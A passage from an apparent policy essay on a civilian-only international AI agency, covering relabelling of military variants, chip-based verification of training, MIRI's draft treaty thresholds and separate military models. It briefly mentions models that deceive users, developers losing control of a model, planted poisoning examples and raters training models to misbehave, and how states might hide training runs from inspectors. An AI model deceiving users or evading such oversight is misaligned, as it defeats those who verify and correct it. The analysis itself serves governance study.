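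A government could pay far more. One percent of the $55 billion requested for the Pentagon's autonomous systems group would be $550 million, enough to train a frontier model from scratch. So the cost of relabelling would deter a company acting alone much more than it would deter a rich state.

A company could easily relabel a variant, because it would only have to stop offering that version to civilian agencies. If the testing agency had already examined the base model, it would still know about most of the variant's abilities, but not which safeguards the fine-tuning had removed.

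A government could also classify a project during training and release the model to the public a year later. The agency could insist on testing the model before release, much as the EU makes civilian bodies responsible for the military systems they adopt. The test might catch a faulty product, but it would come too late if someone had already stolen the weights or if the developers had lost control of the model during secret use.

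### Checking training instead of use

An agency cannot enforce a boundary it cannot check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could verify rules on AI work that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each state had described its declared work accurately and was doing no undeclared work on that scale.

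Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that record signs of activity such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They conclude that states could eventually be confident in such checks. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the technology, and until they make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner, though their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

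These methods suit the training of large base models. They would probably miss the PLA adaptation, because fine-tuning an open model of ChatBIT's size takes far fewer than thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues also consider limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes. Inspectors might enforce such a limit by checking the training data for material about weapons, but small models, which are often good enough for narrow military tasks, would escape the check.

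That is a good reason to regulate training and release but not later military use. Trager and colleagues give two more reasons to regulate early. Training takes much more computing power than running a finished model, so fewer organisations can do it, and a model is harder to contain once it has been trained. An agency working at this stage would also not see military operations.

Secrecy around shared data centres is a serious obstacle to this plan, because inspectors must account for nearly all the chips to show that nobody has hidden a training run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and reserves 20,000 for classified customers. Even if inspectors accounted for all of the other 80,000, they could not rule out a large secret run, because 20,000 chips are more than enough for work on the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. To rule one out, the agency would also have to check that the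 exempt chips are doing exempt work.

States could reduce the problem by keeping classified chips in separate buildings and declaring how many there are without saying what they do. Inspectors would then know how many chips they could not monitor. Some governments would treat even that number as secret, since others could use it to estimate how much AI their armed forces can run.

Inspectors might also worry that a civilian data centre was secretly doing military work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may often be able to rely on their intelligence agencies to find military sites. Where they cannot, secure devices attached to civilian chips could block certain kinds of training, such as training on risky biological data. More speculatively, a device might detect that a chip was operating a military drone and lock the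 chip. Such a lock would suit a country that had promised to keep certain computers civilian, but it would be useless for a company whose normal business includes selling openly to both the public and the Pentagon.

Open weights are a harder problem for a rule on release. No one can recall a published model, so an agency would have only one chance to decide. It could try to remove the model's safeguards and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but testing would not stop an army from using the model to sort intelligence.

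A treaty could either let the agency block a release because a foreign army would probably use the model, or require it to ignore that possibility, but the drafters would need to say which. Under the first rule the agency would be making decisions about military AI, while under the second it would have to disregard one of the most predictable results of the release.

### What the mandate would leave out

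A civilian-only mandate could catch dangers that begin in the base model, but it could miss those that come from how an army uses the model. An agency that examined the base model might find that it can help design biological weapons or tends to deceive users, and these findings would matter to every customer, including the armed forces. But a model might summarise documents well and still misjudge which vehicle in a photograph is a lawful target, and tests for office work would not reveal this.

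Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* warns that people can put civilian technology to military use without appropriate tests or safeguards. One DeepMind researcher made a similar complaint about Google's classified deal. A civilian safety certificate might increase this risk if officers took it as evidence that a model was ready for combat.

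An agency that concentrates on the largest models could also miss military systems that need much less computing. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have worried too much about AI helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets is the more immediate danger. It cites Israeli systems such as Lavender, which used personal data to help select targets in Gaza and, according to the paper, contributed to many civilian deaths. These were not general-purpose models, and a rule based on the size of a training run can leave out such systems even though they already affect who is killed.

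This is strong evidence that a civilian-only mandate would exempt some of what matters most. Its defenders, such as Trager and colleagues, can accept this and still say a partial mandate is better than none. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single agency could handle AI's very different problems or reconcile its members' priorities. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), also prefer separate rules for each sector. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepts the EU's reasons for excluding military AI but argues that the exclusion makes strict norms for it more urgent.

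Another defence of separate rules is that states have more to gain from cooperating on civilian AI. According to *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states tend to see national security as zero-sum, and this may apply less to non-military AI. Shared models weaken this defence, because if an army can use its country's best civilian model, a rival has a military reason to slow that model's development. The United States already restricts chip sales that would help China's civilian developers, partly because the PLA uses their models.

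The strongest objection to a civilian-only mandate is that it could push dangerous work into military projects. If only civilian projects faced licences and delays, a government in a hurry would have a reason to move its most ambitious training into military ones, and the agency might then do more harm than good. Nobody can measure this effect, because no such agency exists. For now, the size of the civilian market gives companies a strong reason to keep selling their main models to the public, so most frontier training would probably stay within the mandate.

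Trager and colleagues think influence will run in the other direction, with people coming to expect military AI to meet civilian safety rules. But Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which put speed ahead of caution, suggests that the Pentagon will not adopt civilian standards just because companies do, though it may still benefit from them through the base models it buys.

### Would states refuse it?

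Leaving the military out is meant to make an agreement easier to reach, and the record on military AI suggests this is sensible. Tsagas, in *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, blames the lack of progress on states' fear of giving rivals an advantage. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that the United States is stepping back from leadership on the subject.

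Shared use could bring the same fear into a civilian agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" "fundamentally flawed" when applied to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. They argue that to verify limits on such a model, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, training data and how people use it.

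How much this openness harms security depends on who inspects and what they see, so Vaynman and Volpe go too far when they write that the harms "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint. Under the IAIO proposal, for example, foreign officials would not examine American models themselves. Some technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe would check a training run without revealing the code or data, if engineers can make them secure.

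Some evidence also suggests that governments will tolerate outside rules on shared models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to American companies that sell there, even when the Pentagon uses the same base model. But most EU members are US allies, and Washington would be much less willing to give Chinese officials the information these rules require.

A mandate that covered everyone would face stronger resistance. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to prevent superhuman AI, shows what it might involve. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the limits depend on the number of calculations used in training:

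| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| **More than 10²²** | Inspectors monitor the training |
| **More than 10²³** | Banned if it is further training of an existing model |
| **More than 10²⁴** | Banned for any training |

Inspectors would have monitored the training of LLaMA-13B (roughly 8 × 10²² calculations), and the treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3.3 × 10²⁴). The separate limit on further training would stop a developer or army from greatly improving a permitted base model.

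American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run on site. Countries would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked to buy exactly 16 H100s, the most it could have kept outside those facilities under this rule.

A mandate that covered everyone would avoid the problem of separating civilian from military use, but the Pentagon and the PLA would have to let each other's inspectors approve large parts of their AI work. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concedes that the political will does not yet exist and that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so it proposes starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. It also lists secret state-backed projects among the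 main threats to the treaty, so hidden military work would still be a danger without the civilian limit.

Governments might still refuse a civilian-only agency, especially if it wanted close access to models their armed forces use, but they have much stronger reasons to refuse one that also covers their armed forces. The risk of refusal is therefore a better reason to limit what inspectors see than to extend the agency's mandate to military use.

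### Building separate military models

A more direct solution would be to stop using the same models for military and civilian purposes. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate" military systems and personal data from commercial models. They base this on security and privacy concerns and do not discuss the mandate of an international agency.

The first concern is personal data. Companies train commercial models on information about ordinary people, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers. The same information can help an army find and track people. Attackers can sometimes recover parts of the training data from a model's answers, so an enemy might be able to get this information without the model's weights.

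Commercial models are also difficult to secure. Someone could plant harmful examples on websites that developers later use for training, or a worker who rates a model's answers could deliberately train it to behave badly. Armed forces normally want a record of where every part of a critical system came from, but commercial developers cannot supply one for all the data and human labour behind their models. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a warning from Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were not recommended for operations.

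*Mind the Gap* recommends that governments assess whether they can build military-only models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that these models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from them. A ministry that wanted a model with broad abilities would also need a vast amount of text, and taking that text from the web would bring back much of the personal data and many of the planted examples it was trying to avoid.

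Separating military models from commercial ones would answer the complaint that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, but it would also enlarge the military exemption. When an army uses a commercial base model, a civilian agency can at least examine that model. The agency could not examine a model the army trained itself. An army might also be less cautious with a model that no public customer would ever test. Separation would therefore strengthen the complaint that the mandate misses what matters.

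A separate military model would also be expensive. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so its developer would have to keep pace with several companies backed by billions of dollars in civilian business. Smaller countries could not attempt this. The Belfer Center (2025) notes that the up-front cost and export controls on advanced chips make it prohibitive for them to build national models. Licensing commercial models has given them a cheaper way to adopt military AI. A strict rule on separation would leave military frontier models to a few rich states. Some people would welcome that outcome, though the excluded countries would not.

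A civilian-only mandate can keep military and civilian models separate only where the developer or the government controls the weights, because it could not stop an army from downloading an open-weight model. The United States could forbid OpenAI to supply the Pentagon with models built on its public base model, but the PLA, or anyone else, could still fine-tune Qwen.

Some writers favour less complete separation. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (whose main authors are Riley Simmons-Edler and Jean Dong) asks universities and companies to publish their own commitments to keep civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding apart. It also suggests review boards for projects with military implications. The commitments would be voluntary and vary between institutions, and a company could easily drop them, as Google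 did with its pledge on weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on features that make military AI visibly different. Military systems might run on distinct hardware and isolated networks, or carry digital watermarks that civilian models lack. Companies would have a reason to join if governments paid more for compliant systems and shut other suppliers out of their markets. Adding these features would cost much less than building military-only models because it would not require a separate training run.

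Vaynman and Volpe themselves describe a problem the proposal must overcome. They expect AI to let armed forces convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months. A state could follow the standards in peacetime and then load civilian weights onto military computers when a war began. Watermarks and separate networks would help an inspector identify the systems a state was willing to show, but would give much less assurance about what it could do in a crisis.

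For a civilian-only agency, the most useful point to separate civilian and military work might be after pre-training. Companies could use one base model for both, but fine-tune and host the military version with separate staff and computers. Classified networks already require some of this. The agency could then examine the base model without entering a military site. If Claude Gov came from the same base as public Claude, the agency's rules would cover that base but not Central Command's use of Claude Gov to identify targets.
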